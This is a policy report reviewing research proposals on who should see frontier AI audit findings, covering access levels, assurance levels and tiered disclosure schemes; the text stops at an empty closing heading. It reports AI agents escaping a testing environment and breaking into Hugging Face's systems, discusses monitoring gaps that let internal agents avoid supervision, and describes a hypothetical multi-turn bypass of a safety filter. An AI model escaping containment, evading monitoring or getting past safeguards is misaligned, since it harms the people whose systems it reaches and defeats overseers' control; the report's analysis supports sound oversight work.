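# Who should see the findings of frontier AI audits: researchers' proposals for tiered disclosure

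## What does an audit of a frontier AI developer produce, and who might read it?

Frontier AI means general-purpose AI models and systems that perform at or near the best current level. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build them. These companies hold most of the information an outsider would need to judge the systems' safety, including test results, training records, safeguard designs and notes from the meetings where releases were decided. In a third-party audit, someone independent of the developer examines such material against stated criteria and reports the findings. Under proposals for tiered disclosure, different readers would receive more or less detailed versions of those findings. For example, a regulator might read the whole report and the public a two-page summary.

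Audits of this kind have moved quickly from academic papers into policy. New York City, California and the European Union have all passed laws that require audits or related assessments of some AI systems. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko describes independent auditors as an increasingly important part of plans to control frontier AI, but warns that the systems change faster than the methods for evaluating them.

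### Audits, evaluations and a company's own tests

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, define an audit as a systematic evaluation of an AI system, its development and its behaviour against criteria set in advance. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in their proposal *Frontier AI Auditing*, give the auditor two jobs. The first is to verify particular claims, for instance that a training run used as much computing power as the company stated. The second is to evaluate the company's systems and practices against relevant standards, which may come from the law, industry practice or the company's own safety policy. Both jobs require information that the company does not publish.

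Researchers use "third-party" in two senses. Cen and Alur use it only for auditors whom the audited organisation has not hired, such as a regulator's staff or a journalist, and they call a hired outsider "external". Brundage and colleagues use it for any independent outsider, hired or not, which is the usual sense in writing on frontier AI. The difference matters because an auditor who depends on the company for the next contract, or for continued access, has a reason to please it.

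Developers also test their own models. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry association of frontier developers, describes how internal teams first measure dangerous capabilities and then assess the safeguards meant to contain them. Outside assessors may confirm or supplement that work. The internal teams know the systems well, but they work for a company that also wants to ship a product. Brundage and colleagues point to pressure on safety staff to narrow their questions or sign off early.

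A single model evaluation covers much less than an audit, even when an outsider runs it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, describes the most common kind in its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The tester gives a model a set of questions, a program (often another language model) marks the answers, and the score is taken as a measure of one defined ability, such as answering graduate-level science questions. The guide does not cover several other kinds of test: attempts to break a model's safeguards, trials of AI agents on long tasks, measurements of how a model tends to behave, and studies of whether it helps people do things they could not otherwise do. Even all these tests together would not show who at the company has the authority to switch off a safeguard.

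In this report, "evaluator" means an outside organisation that tests models or practices, whether or not its work amounts to an audit. Examples are the non-profit METR, Apollo Research and the British government's AI Security Institute. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that frontier AI auditing in their full sense of the term did not yet exist, although they counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at their lowest grade.

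### The contents of a report

These reports have no standard form yet. The outline below roughly follows the template that Brundage and colleagues propose, and adds the details of access and methods that a reader needs to interpret a report.

| Part of the report | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Scope | The risks and systems examined, what the auditor left out, and why (including any refusal of access) |
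| Access received | What the auditor could query, inspect or read, for how long, and which staff they could interview |
| Methods | The tests, document reviews and interviews, and the criteria behind them |
| Evidence | Test results, logs, excerpts from documents |
| Conclusions | The auditor's judgement, the reasoning behind it, and any reservations |
| Assurance level | A stated grade of how much confidence the conclusions deserve |
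| Validity conditions | The model version, settings and other assumptions on which the conclusions depend |
| Recommendations | What the company should repair or change |

An audit's conclusions mean little without the rows on access and assurance. An auditor might report no sign that a model can help with new kinds of cyberattack. If the auditor spent three weeks sending questions to the model, this means only that a small team found nothing in the places it had time to look. The same finding would deserve more trust from an auditor who had spent months with the company's logs and had repeated its internal tests. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four assurance levels. At the lowest, which they loosely estimate would cost $300,000 to $600,000, the auditor takes much of what the company states on trust. At the highest, the auditor should be able to detect deliberate deception by a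 company that exploits every opportunity to cheat. They judged the upper two levels beyond current technical and organisational means.

They also want a second auditor with the unredacted report and the same access to be able to repeat the key steps and reach similar conclusions. This is reasonable, but it requires the full report to include prompts, settings and results in usable detail. That detail makes the full report the most convincing version and also the most dangerous one to leak.

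### The possible readers

Managers and the board have the most direct use for the findings, since they can order repairs. Without an auditor, a board depends largely on the staff whose work is in question for its information. Regulators use the findings to check whether the company has kept to the law or its published commitments, and to decide whether they need to act. Other government bodies have their own reasons to read them. A ministry may be about to buy the system for hospitals or the armed forces, a security agency may worry about model theft, and public AI institutes in Britain and the United States test some models themselves before release.

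Most business customers lack the expertise to examine a frontier model, so they can use a shared, independent assessment instead of each attempting their own. Relying on a credible audit may also help them show later that they took reasonable care before deploying the system. Insurers and investors want to compare developers. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI-related harm from their coverage altogether, and Brundage and colleagues argue that without verified information the market cannot distinguish careful developers from careless ones or price their risks.

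Researchers and rival evaluators mainly want to know whether a test measured what its designers intended and whether its results can be compared with those of other tests. The Canadian AI Safety Institute, in a piece that UK AISI summarises, favours openness about an evaluation's purpose and method, except for sensitive details about weapons, cyberattacks or ways to bypass safeguards.

The public includes people who will never use the product but would suffer if it failed badly. Any summary a company publishes for them is also available to competitors, criminals and foreign intelligence services.

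### Four kinds of access

A language model consists largely of weights, which are numbers set during training. When someone types a question, the model computes more numbers, called activations, layer by layer to produce an answer. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes kinds of access by how much of this an auditor can see.

An auditor with black-box access sends queries and reads the outputs, much as a ChatGPT user does, although a developer may also let the auditor query versions without the usual safeguards. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigned to possible next words. White-box access lets the auditor inspect all of the model's weights and activations and train it further, which can bring out harmful abilities that don't appear in normal use. Outside-the-box access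 covers material around the model, such as source code, training data, internal documents and the results of the developer's own tests. An auditor may have extensive access of one kind and none of another, so one who can inspect every weight may still not know what the company's safety team has reported.

The boundaries between these labels are not fixed. Brundage and colleagues place the model's written intermediate reasoning under grey-box access, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators with black-box access sometimes see it too. Brundage and colleagues place training data under white-box access, while Casper and colleagues place it under outside-the-box access. It is better for an audit report to state exactly what the auditor could see than to rely on these labels.

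Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone miss rare failures and can mislead, since the results depend on which questions the auditor thought to ask. Cen and Alur defend this query-only, or "black-box", access as the minimum every auditor should have. They argue that its evidence can be traced unambiguously to the system itself, and that the developer need not expose its technology. They accept that it cannot show whether the developer follows good practice.

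Cen returned to the problem with two colleagues in an experiment. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to play the auditor, then varied how many layers of the target model each could see, how many queries it could make and how large it was. The answer depended on the task:

- When the "auditor" had to estimate how differently a model treated two groups of people, extra queries and a larger network helped more than deeper access.
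- When it had to catch a developer passing off the model's answer to one input as its answer to another, access was decisive.
- When it had to detect lies by four large language models, the first layer of internals was crucial and deeper ones were not. On unfamiliar types of lie, more access did not always improve the result.

The first two tasks used small models the researchers built for the purpose, so the results apply only loosely to frontier systems. Still, they are evidence against the assumption that giving auditors more access always helps them find more problems.

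### Access, object and disclosure

How deeply an auditor may look, which part of the company the auditor examines, and who learns the result are separate questions, though the terms used for them are easy to confuse. Charnock and colleagues propose three numbered access levels, which describe what an evaluator receives from the developer. The four assurance levels of Brundage and colleagues describe how far a reader should trust the conclusions. Neither scale determines who sees the findings, so an audit at the top of either could produce a report that only the chief executive reads.

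An audit may examine one model, a product built around several models, or the whole company. Brundage and colleagues favour auditing the whole company, including its computing hardware and decision-making as well as its AI systems. They worry that an audit could be accurate about what it examined but still misjudge the risk. An auditor might find the flagship chatbot well controlled and never hear of an internal tool with much wider permissions, or might approve the security of the public interface while thieves could reach the model's weights by another route. Publishing such an audit more widely would only give more people an incomplete account.

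A recent incident shows all three limits, on scope, access and disclosure. Autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only external investigation consisted of three researchers working for six days at OpenAI's offices. They were limited to seven questions agreed in advance, and they could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report, which limited disclosure. If OpenAI had given up that right, the public would have read a fuller account of the same seven questions, but the researchers still could not have tested the main model.

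Tiered disclosure addresses only the last of these matters, and deeper access makes it harder to settle. Charnock and colleagues expect that with deeper access, evaluators will miss fewer dangerous capabilities and wrongly report fewer. They add that an evaluator who can retrain a model and study its safety filters learns how to get past them, and that this knowledge would help an attacker if it leaked and could embarrass the company if it became public. Other findings reveal how the model works, which competitors would like to copy. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), a person with knowledge of past dealings with the developers said that what the developers regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what others need to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions. Brundage and colleagues present audits as possible evidence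 in court that a company behaved responsibly, and by the same reasoning an unfavourable audit is useful to whoever is suing it.

Suppose that a developer's filter is meant to block requests for help in attacking water-treatment plants. An auditor finds that it fails in 41 of 50 trials when the user spreads the request over several messages and phrases one of them in a particular way. The full report gives the messages, their order and the date on which company staff first noticed the problem. A regulator could repeat the test, demand a repair and rerun the test to see whether the repair worked. An attacker could copy the messages. A competitor might learn something about the filter's design, and a plaintiff's lawyer would be most interested in the date. Removing the messages from the public version would keep attackers from copying them, but a statement that the filter usually fails in long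 conversations would still help attackers decide what to try. If the company softens this to "some safeguards need improvement", the statement no longer helps attackers, but it also doesn't help a water company decide whether to buy the system.

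## What did the four papers of 2020 to 2024 say the public and regulators should see?

In the water-plant example, the auditor has to tell the company about the weak filter, and must then decide what to tell a regulator, the customers and everyone else. Four papers from 2020 to 2024 deal with parts of that decision, but always as a side issue. Their main subjects are how outsiders can check a company's claims, how to organise audits of language models, what makes outside scrutiny effective, and how much access auditors need. Much of their discussion of who should see the findings is in single sentences and appendices, and only one paper sorts an audit's findings by audience.

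### Trusting a claim without seeing the evidence

By 2020 dozens of organisations had published ethical principles for AI, but outsiders had few ways to check whether the organisations followed them. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) recommended ten ways, including third-party auditing, to support "verifiable claims", meaning statements specific enough that evidence can count for or against them.

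The authors accepted that developers have good reasons to keep some things private, such as trade secrets, personal data and details of systems that someone could misuse. They also saw that companies might be tempted to use these reasons to avoid scrutiny altogether. An auditor can check a claim against a company's confidential records and tell outsiders whether it is accurate without showing them the records. This works only if outsiders trust the auditor, so the authors wanted auditors with a reputation to lose, and wanted governments and civil society groups to hold those auditors to account.

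They did not settle what outsiders should learn beyond that. They listed four forms that auditing could take:

- an independent body audits companies, with government-backed power to police and punish them;
- several agencies carry out the audit within a government;
- one or more private expert organisations do it;
- the company audits itself and then publishes some of the results.

The paper makes publication part of the definition only for self-audits, and it does not say who chooses which results to publish. It says independent auditors' results "might be made publicly available", as often happens in other industries, to increase confidence that the audit was done properly. Readers would need more than a pass or fail verdict to judge an auditor's work, but the paper does not say how much more. Its formal recommendation is for companies, civil society groups and policymakers to set up a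 task force on how to conduct and fund audits. It suggests that the task force look for ways to handle sensitive intellectual property, but does not ask it to work out which readers should get which findings.

The paper's proposal for sharing reports of AI accidents is closer to tiered disclosure, and more developed, than anything it offers for audit findings. Reporting an AI failure helps everyone else learn from it but embarrasses the company that reports it. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggested that a neutral third party, bound by a non-disclosure agreement, collect reports from companies and remove identifying details. Some incidents would be public and others password-protected, with or without the company's name, giving four combinations of audience and anonymity.

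They also made two smaller suggestions. Companies that use red teams, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, should share their methods and any relevant information that is not proprietary. Companies should also try paying outsiders who report flaws. They noted that in computer security, someone who finds a flaw commonly gives the company a limited time to respond before going public, but AI had no such custom. Under this custom, disclosure depends on timing as well as on who the reader is, because a detail that is dangerous to publish today may be harmless once the company has repaired the fault. They recognized that some AI flaws have no ready repair, and thought that documenting these for users could still be worthwhile.

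A year later, some of the same people wrote a shorter version for the journal *Science*. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) specifies more precisely that the auditor hands over either testimony that a claim is true or the restricted information in anonymised or aggregated form. This suits an audit for discrimination, where the auditor can publish error rates for each group and keep the personal records private. It suits the water-plant filter less well, because the aggregate result is itself useful to an attacker. Someone who reads that the filter failed in 41 of 50 trials learns that it is worth attacking.

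### Different outputs for different audiences

*Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) went further in matching findings to readers. It proposed three kinds of audit, each feeding into the others. Governance audits examine the company, model audits a language model before release, and application audits the products that the company or other firms ("downstream developers") build on it.

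| Kind of audit | What the auditor examines | Who receives the findings | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Procedures, responsibilities, risk management and records of how the company developed the model | Management and directors get a full report on the weaknesses; law enforcers and downstream developers may get selected evidence | Usually nothing |
| Model | Performance, robustness, truthfulness, leakage of training data, and the training data itself | The developer learns the model's limits so that it can redesign the model; downstream developers learn them so that they can use it suitably | Not specified |
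| Application | Whether a product is lawful, fits the model's intended use and harms people or the environment | Anyone who consults the published results, including enforcement bodies | At least a summary, ideally in a public registry |

In the table, fewer people generally read an audit's results when the auditor has more access, although the paper does not state this as a rule. Governance auditors need the most access, including to premises, documents and staff, and they work under non-disclosure agreements. They should also examine the safeguards on high-risk projects that the company may not want to discuss in public. Application auditors can often manage with the product and its published documentation.

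This arrangement fits poorly with the authors' statement that publicising the results of governance audits "prevents companies from covering up undesirable outcomes" and encourages better behaviour. On the next page they note that such reports usually stay private. The statements don't strictly conflict, since "usually" may only describe custom in other industries. But the authors suggest a public summary for application audits and none for governance audits, so it is hard to see how the benefit they describe would come about.

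An example from Mökander and colleagues also favours publication. Researchers had found that commercial systems for classifying gender in images were less accurate for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. After the findings came out, all the providers quickly improved their systems. Mökander and colleagues take this as a sign that poor risk management was to blame, but it also suggests that companies can act fast once a failure is public. This is only one case, and an easy one, because nobody could use the error rates to cause harm.

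For frontier AI, a model audit would examine whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, and a governance audit would examine whether the company would hold back such a model. If a regulator applied the table unchanged, the public could read about bias in a recruitment tool but might learn nothing about the decision to release the model underneath it. The paper was about language models in general, though, and most of the risks it listed were more immediate, such as discrimination, misinformation, leaks of private data and fraud.

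Regulators would see only a little more. They may receive evidence selected from the governance audit, partly so that the company can show it has obeyed the law, but the authors do not say who selects it. They deliberately leave aside who should conduct audits and how to make companies act on them, though they list private firms, a government agency, an industry body, non-profit organisations and an international organisation as possible auditors. The choice of auditor affects disclosure more than they acknowledge, because a government agency that carries out an audit already has the full report, whereas a regulator relying on a private firm's audit may see only what the audited company passes on.

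### Control over the results

In *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023) argue that users, civil society groups and policymakers all need reliable information about what a model can do, whether it behaves as its users and developers intend, and how it affects the world. With this information, users can choose better systems and put pressure on developers, civil society groups can campaign for better rules, and policymakers can write them. They cannot depend on developers alone to provide it. Tobacco companies, for example, concealed for about fifty years data showing that their products were harmful.

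The authors set out six requirements for outside scrutiny, which they call ASPIRE after the initials:

- **Access** to the models and to information about their development and use.
- **Searching attitude**, which means looking for unknown problems as well as running standard tests.
- **Proportionality**, with closer scrutiny for riskier models.
- **Independence** from the developer.
- **Resources**, including money, computing power and enough time.
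- **Expertise**, drawn from many fields.

The paper covers disclosure under independence rather than as a separate item among the six. It argues that a developer must give up some control over four decisions: who does the scrutiny and on what pay, which questions they ask and how, what access they get, and what happens to the results. It adds that if a developer can stop scrutinisers from informing the people who need to know, it can stop anyone from making effective use of the findings.

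Independence in the first three decisions is therefore not enough. Suppose a regulator picks the auditor, the auditor chooses the questions and the company opens every file. If the contract also lets the company decide who sees the findings, the regulator may still learn nothing. The company's engineers could fix the problems the auditor found, but the audit would not hold the company to account.

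The authors want the developer to give up "some" control but do not say how much. A company could presumably still remove a trade secret from a published report without violating their principle. They also urge policymakers to make sure that companies cannot impose unreasonable non-disclosure agreements, but they do not define "unreasonable". This request is in an appendix, as part of a recommendation to cut red tape through standard contracts. An auditor should clearly be willing to keep secret the exact messages that defeat the water-plant filter, and no contract should stop the auditor from telling a regulator that the filter fails. A clause that bars publication until the company has fixed the fault, with no deadline, is harder to judge, because it protects the public if the fix is quick but shields the company if it delays.

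Anderljung and colleagues were just as concerned about leaks. They would require companies to give access to qualified scrutinisers, and suggest that qualification depend partly on whether someone can be trusted not to leak dangerous information. This would vet the people who look, but it leaves open what they may later publish. The paper lists a model's capabilities first among the things that users, civil society and policymakers should know about, but also includes them, with the model's size and training methods, among the facts whose spread could help malicious actors build a similar model. Both can be true, because saying that a model gives real help to a trained biologist is a very different disclosure from publishing the transcript that proves it. The paper does not draw that distinction, although a tiered scheme depends on it.

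### Disclosing how the audit was done

Casper and colleagues focus more on whether readers can understand an audit than on who reads it. One of their two main conclusions is that properly interpreting an audit's results requires knowing the auditor's access and methods. They don't say who should receive this information, but their argument applies to anyone who relies on the results, so even the shortest public summary should include it.

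They wanted this because they worried that a weak audit can be worse than none if it leads regulators and the public to trust a system on false grounds and lets a company look responsible without investing in safety. Companies may also disclose only the parts that suit them. Stating that the auditor had only put questions to the model would not solve either problem, but it would make a misleading claim easier to spot.

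Publishing methods has a drawback, which the same paper mentions in passing. A developer who knows the test questions can train a model to answer them well without fixing the underlying fault. On the other hand, Casper and colleagues quote Anthropic as regretting, after METR had evaluated its models, that its staff had not known more about METR's approach, because they could have helped METR find more. The sensible compromise is probably to publish a general description of the methods and withhold some of the exact questions, at least while the tests are in use.

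On secrecy in general, Casper and colleagues present audits as a middle way. A company that keeps its system entirely secret is as safe as it can be from leaks, but nobody outside can examine the system. Releasing everything allows the most scrutiny and also gives the system to people who would misuse it. In an audit, a few people look closely and others get some of the benefit. To make close inspection safe, the authors propose three kinds of safeguard:

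- **Technical:** auditors work through an interface that lets them run tests on the model's internals while the weights stay on the company's servers. In one version they design their tests on a mock model and then submit them to run on the real one. Some combinations of outputs could still let an auditor reconstruct the weights, so the company needs a way to object to a request and have someone rule on the objection.
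- **Physical:** auditors work in a secure room on the company's premises. The authors compare this to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit nuclear sites.
- **Legal:** auditors accept confidentiality clauses, training in handling sensitive material, and rules against conflicts of interest, as financial auditors do.

The paper adds that employees may be more likely than auditors to carry know-how to a competitor, since AI companies regularly hire each other's researchers. This is a good answer to a company that says outside access is too risky, but it doesn't settle what to publish, because the technical and physical safeguards control what auditors can take away and have little bearing on what they write. An auditor who has worked in the secure room must still decide whether the report should quote the messages that got past the filter. Only the confidentiality clauses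 apply to the report itself, and Anderljung and colleagues feared that companies would abuse them.

The paper's description of current practice is now out of date. As of January 2024, outside audits of the leading models had, as far as was publicly known, relied on queries to the model and limited documentation. Two years later, Brundage and colleagues still found deeper access "highly limited" and dependent on the developer's goodwill. By then, Charnock and colleagues report, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI required its signatories to give evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Later in 2026, a few evaluators gained access similar to that of employees at Anthropic and OpenAI through embedded assessments. Goyal and colleagues contrast such a small group with a much larger group of outside auditors, who have more independence but less access.

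The advice to disclose access has had limited effect. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 evaluation reports on advanced models from 2023 to 2025. Only seven gave any information about the evaluators' access and resources, and those seven gave only the minimum. Most of the 20 reports came from developers, but outside evaluators did not do much better, including this information in three of their seven reports. Only two of the 21 laws, standards and company policies reviewed in the paper called for it.

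Staufer and colleagues, who include Casper, propose the "audit card", a standard set of facts about who carried out an evaluation, what they examined, how, with what access, on what terms and with what review. They leave who should receive the cards outside their scope, but mention redaction as a way to protect sensitive parts. Some of the ten experts they interviewed said that policymakers read evaluation reports only at a high level because they lack time and technical knowledge. Several wanted the contents prioritised for each group of users, which the researchers left to future work. A full report sent to a ministry may therefore inform nobody there, and a good summary is useful to officials as well as to the public.

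### Shared ground and missing rules

An auditor could follow all four papers at once. In the water-plant case, the company would get the whole finding, and the firms building on its model would learn of the filter's limits. The company could not stop the auditor from warning the people who need to know, but only people with a reason to see the dangerous messages would get them. Anyone who read the result would also learn what access the auditor had and how the trials worked. All four groups of researchers want auditors to see more than the public does, and expect at least some of what auditors learn to reach people outside the company.

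None of the four papers provides the rules needed to turn this into a working scheme. They do not say whether the public should get the figure of 41 failures in 50 trials or only a statement that the filter is unreliable. None proposes giving regulators a right to the full report of an audit that someone else carried out. Brundage and colleagues noted in 2020 that security researchers give companies a deadline, but none of the four papers sets one for audit findings. They also do not say who should decide when the auditor thinks a passage is merely embarrassing and the company insists that it is dangerous.

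## What would each reader receive under the schemes of 2026, and are the reasons for withholding sound?

Researchers began to fill in these rules before 2026, at first for other kinds of report. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed a system in which developers report on their own models and the topic of the information determines who receives it. Only governments would learn how a developer builds a model, including its architecture, data, computing power and training methods. Governments, other developers and independent experts would learn about dangerous capabilities, accidents, safeguards and the results of safety tests. A developer would have to contribute reports to receive them. The public is not among the recipients. Kolt and colleagues admitted that their categories overlap. For example, a technique for making a model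 behave well counts both as a safeguard and as one of the model's capabilities, so it is unclear whether experts and other developers should learn about it or only governments.

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) discusses something closer to an audit, a voluntary review in which an outsider checks whether a developer follows its own published safety policy. The developer could disclose nothing, announce that a review took place, publish a summary or publish a detailed report, and it could give different readers different versions. Even in the most ambitious of the paper's three suggested packages, the developer would publish only a summary, while business customers, industry bodies and governments would receive a fuller version under confidentiality agreements.

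### A short public summary

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Brundage and colleagues propose that the board and relevant executives receive the full report. Regulators would also receive it "in some cases", which the paper does not specify. Other employees and relevant government bodies "could" receive a lightly redacted version, and everyone else would have access to a standardised summary of the audit's scope, assurance level and conclusions. Disputes between the company and the auditor over redactions would go to arbitration or, once one exists, to a body that sets auditing standards.

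The company may write the public summary itself, provided the auditor attests that it is fair. The attestation stops a company from presenting a bad result as a good one, but a fair summary can still leave out what a reader most wanted to know. To reduce bias, Homewood and colleagues had suggested that the reviewer write it, as often happens in finance. Brundage and colleagues expect companies to have a chance to repair faults before the results come out, so the public may read about a company in better condition than when the auditor first examined it.

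Since the summary contains little evidence, readers depend heavily on its assurance level. The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) differ in what the auditor relies on and in what the auditor could still have missed:

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Typically a few weeks of tests on one system, and largely the company's own statements | Practice may differ from the documents, and the company may have systems it never mentioned |
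| AAL-2, moderate | Months of evidence gathered directly, including interviews and repeats of some internal tests | Faults in areas the auditor did not sample, or sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years of monitoring, with access to all models, staff and relevant decisions | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks, including of computing hardware, designed to catch active deception | Entirely new methods of evasion |

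Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor, so a high level does not mean that the company is safe. Readers of the summary cannot check whether the audit deserved its level. At AAL-3, an oversight body would receive the unredacted report and could inspect the audit on their behalf.

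### A detailed public report

Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, reach a different conclusion about the public version. They discuss embedded assessments, which give assessors employee-like access, and concentrate on the risks from AI that developers use internally. They consider the same four degrees of disclosure as Homewood and colleagues.

Publishing nothing best protects secrets and may make developers more willing to take part, but outsiders cannot judge the review or press the company to act on it. A statement that a review occurred adds very little, and readers may mistake it for approval. A summary gives the main findings, the evaluators' access and the important uncertainties. It takes less work to prepare than a detailed report, but the parties may disagree about what to include. For example, a company might want to leave out a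 near miss because nobody was harmed, even though it exposed a serious weakness. A detailed report adds the methods, evidence and unresolved questions. It is the most likely to expose sensitive information, and developers may be less willing to agree to it.

Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least quarterly. The developer would have a narrow right to redact sensitive information, while the evaluators would keep editorial control and state whether any redaction affects their conclusions. The developer would also publish which recommendations it accepts, when it will carry them out, and why it declines the others.

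They therefore start from more public disclosure than Homewood and colleagues proposed in their most ambitious package sixteen months earlier, although Sophie Williams worked on both papers. In the meantime, AI agents had escaped from developers' test environments, and the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to host embedded evaluators. These events may have made the 2025 package look modest.

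Escalation, which is separate from publication, means passing a serious or unresolved finding to someone with more authority. Under Charnock and colleagues' proposal, the evaluators first take their findings to a named senior employee responsible for safety, who must oversee the response. If the problem is serious or remains unresolved, it goes to the board or another oversight body. In exceptional cases, a government body could receive a tailored, largely unredacted report. Charnock and colleagues present this last step as an extension of their recommended starting point, and note that it may be hard to establish while assessments are voluntary. They also don't specify what makes a finding serious enough to escalate.

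Which scheme is more open therefore depends on the reader. The public learns much more from Charnock and colleagues' detailed report, but a regulator may learn more under Brundage and colleagues' scheme, which allows the regulator to receive the full report without waiting for the board to fail.

A third design appeared in November in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), which discusses licensed bodies that would check AI systems against set requirements. The company and the body that licenses the checkers would always receive the full record, and a regulator or court would receive it when the company needs to take corrective action. A business using someone else's model would learn how the model performs in that business's setting, but would not receive the developer's secrets. Standards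 bodies and policymakers would get anonymous patterns from many evaluations, and the public would get a statement of what the evaluation covered, its overall result and its limits. Kalkar and colleagues prefer a short public version, as Brundage and colleagues do, but their design ensures that someone outside the company always holds the full record.

### One finding under both schemes

Suppose a developer promises in its safety policy to monitor all the AI agents that write code and run experiments inside the company. An auditor spends four months there and finds that for eleven weeks the monitoring missed about a third of the agents' work. An engineer reported the gap in the third week, but a manager postponed the repair until after a product launch. The company has since closed the gap but has rejected the auditor's recommendation to let safety staff order such repairs themselves.

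| Reader | Brundage and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Board and executives | The full report, including the technical cause, the engineer's warning and the manager's decision | The executive responsible for safety gets the full findings; the board gets them if they are serious or unresolved |
| Other employees | Possibly a lightly redacted report, without the technical cause | The public report, and more if their work requires it |
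| Regulator | The full report in some cases | The public report; under the later extension, a largely unredacted account if the board fails to deal with the problem |
| Other government bodies | Possibly a lightly redacted report | The public report, unless the agreement names them to receive escalated findings |
| Customers, insurers, other developers, researchers and the general public | The scope, "AAL-2", and a conclusion such as "monitoring had a significant gap, which the company has closed" | The size and length of the gap, the evidence for it, the postponed repair, the rejected recommendation and the company's reply, with the technical cause removed if it is still sensitive |

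Neither group prescribes exact wording, so the last row is a guess at what each scheme would produce. If that guess is right, a reader of the summary would not learn that the company knew about the gap for eight weeks. A fair-minded auditor might insist on including this, but the scheme does not clearly require it.

### Dangerous details and trade secrets

Knowing the technical cause of the gap could help an attacker, or an AI agent trying to avoid supervision. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) accepts redactions from public summaries to protect public safety or intellectual property. It points out that companies rarely publish reports of penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into a company's systems. Sharing findings with even a small group can be risky. Homewood and colleagues describe an insider at Amazon Web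 Services who noticed a weakness during a security review and later used it to reach data belonging to the bank Capital One.

The danger is a good reason to withhold the cause until the company has repaired the fault. It does not justify hiding how long the gap lasted or that a manager postponed the repair, because neither fact would help anyone exploit the fault. Even the cause may become safe to publish fairly soon. In one assessment, METR found that Anthropic was failing to monitor work that its agents passed to other agents. Anthropic fixed the bug in less than a day, and METR later described it publicly.

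Other developers' systems may have the same flaw, however. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) calls on developers to coordinate their handling of flaws that carry over from one AI system to another. Publication of such a flaw should probably wait until the other affected developers have had a reasonable time to repair it. Some material stays dangerous much longer. A transcript in which a model gives an expert real help with a biological weapon, for example, remains harmful after the developer has retrained the model.

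Protecting trade secrets is a reason to withhold different details, such as how the developer designed its monitoring software or trained its model, but it is seldom a reason to withhold the fact that the software failed. Kolt and colleagues make this distinction for accidents, where a developer can describe the hazardous use without revealing the model's architecture, training methods, data or computing power. The decision is harder when the safeguard itself is commercially valuable and the auditor cannot explain the failure without explaining the design.

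How a company makes decisions is usually less secret than how it builds its products. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) points out that OpenAI already publicly describes its safety oversight and incident teams and how employees can raise concerns. The paper recommends giving the public only high-level summaries and sharing more sensitive details, such as which employees can use internal models, with regulators and trusted third parties. Trade secrecy is a weak reason for refusing a regulator altogether. Delaney and colleagues hold that confidentiality alone should generally not keep important safety information from a regulator with the legal authority to ask for it.

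### Lawsuits, embarrassment and refusal to take part

The engineer's warning would interest anyone suing the company. Withholding it from the public might make a lawsuit less likely, but would not guarantee that it stayed secret once a suit began. Charnock and colleagues cite a case in which a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach.

Homewood and colleagues add that a review may help to prove negligence if it shows that a company knew of a possible harm and did not respond properly. In the invented case, much of that legal risk comes from the postponed repair, which publication reveals. To reduce the risk, a company might investigate less. Kolt and colleagues worry that a duty to disclose test results could discourage rigorous testing, and suggest "safe harbours" that protect developers from liability arising from their reports. Such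 a rule might reasonably prevent a report from creating new liability, but it should not excuse the eight-week delay merely because the company reported it.

Embarrassment is an even weaker reason for withholding findings. Evaluators look for improprieties so that someone can correct them, and Charnock and colleagues conclude that developers will largely have to accept the reputational risk. A company does have a fair complaint if the auditor is wrong, but the remedy is a chance to correct errors before publication and to publish a reply, both of which Charnock and colleagues support. The auditor can also remove the names of the engineer and the manager without weakening the report.

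Developers' willingness to take part is a more serious concern while assessments remain voluntary. A company that invites evaluators in may suffer for its openness while a more secretive competitor escapes attention. Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers commit together in advance, perhaps by paying a deposit that they get back if they take part in good faith. Homewood and colleagues think employees and managers may cooperate more readily with a confidential review.

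This reason applies to any content a company dislikes. It could justify removing the manager's decision, or even an exit clause that lets the developer block the whole report. Charnock and colleagues say that such a clause might encourage developers to take part, but would let them reduce disclosure to a statement that the assessment happened. None of these researchers measures how many developers would withdraw over a detailed report. If the law required audits, most of the argument would no longer apply, although employees might still be guarded with the auditor.

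### What publication adds

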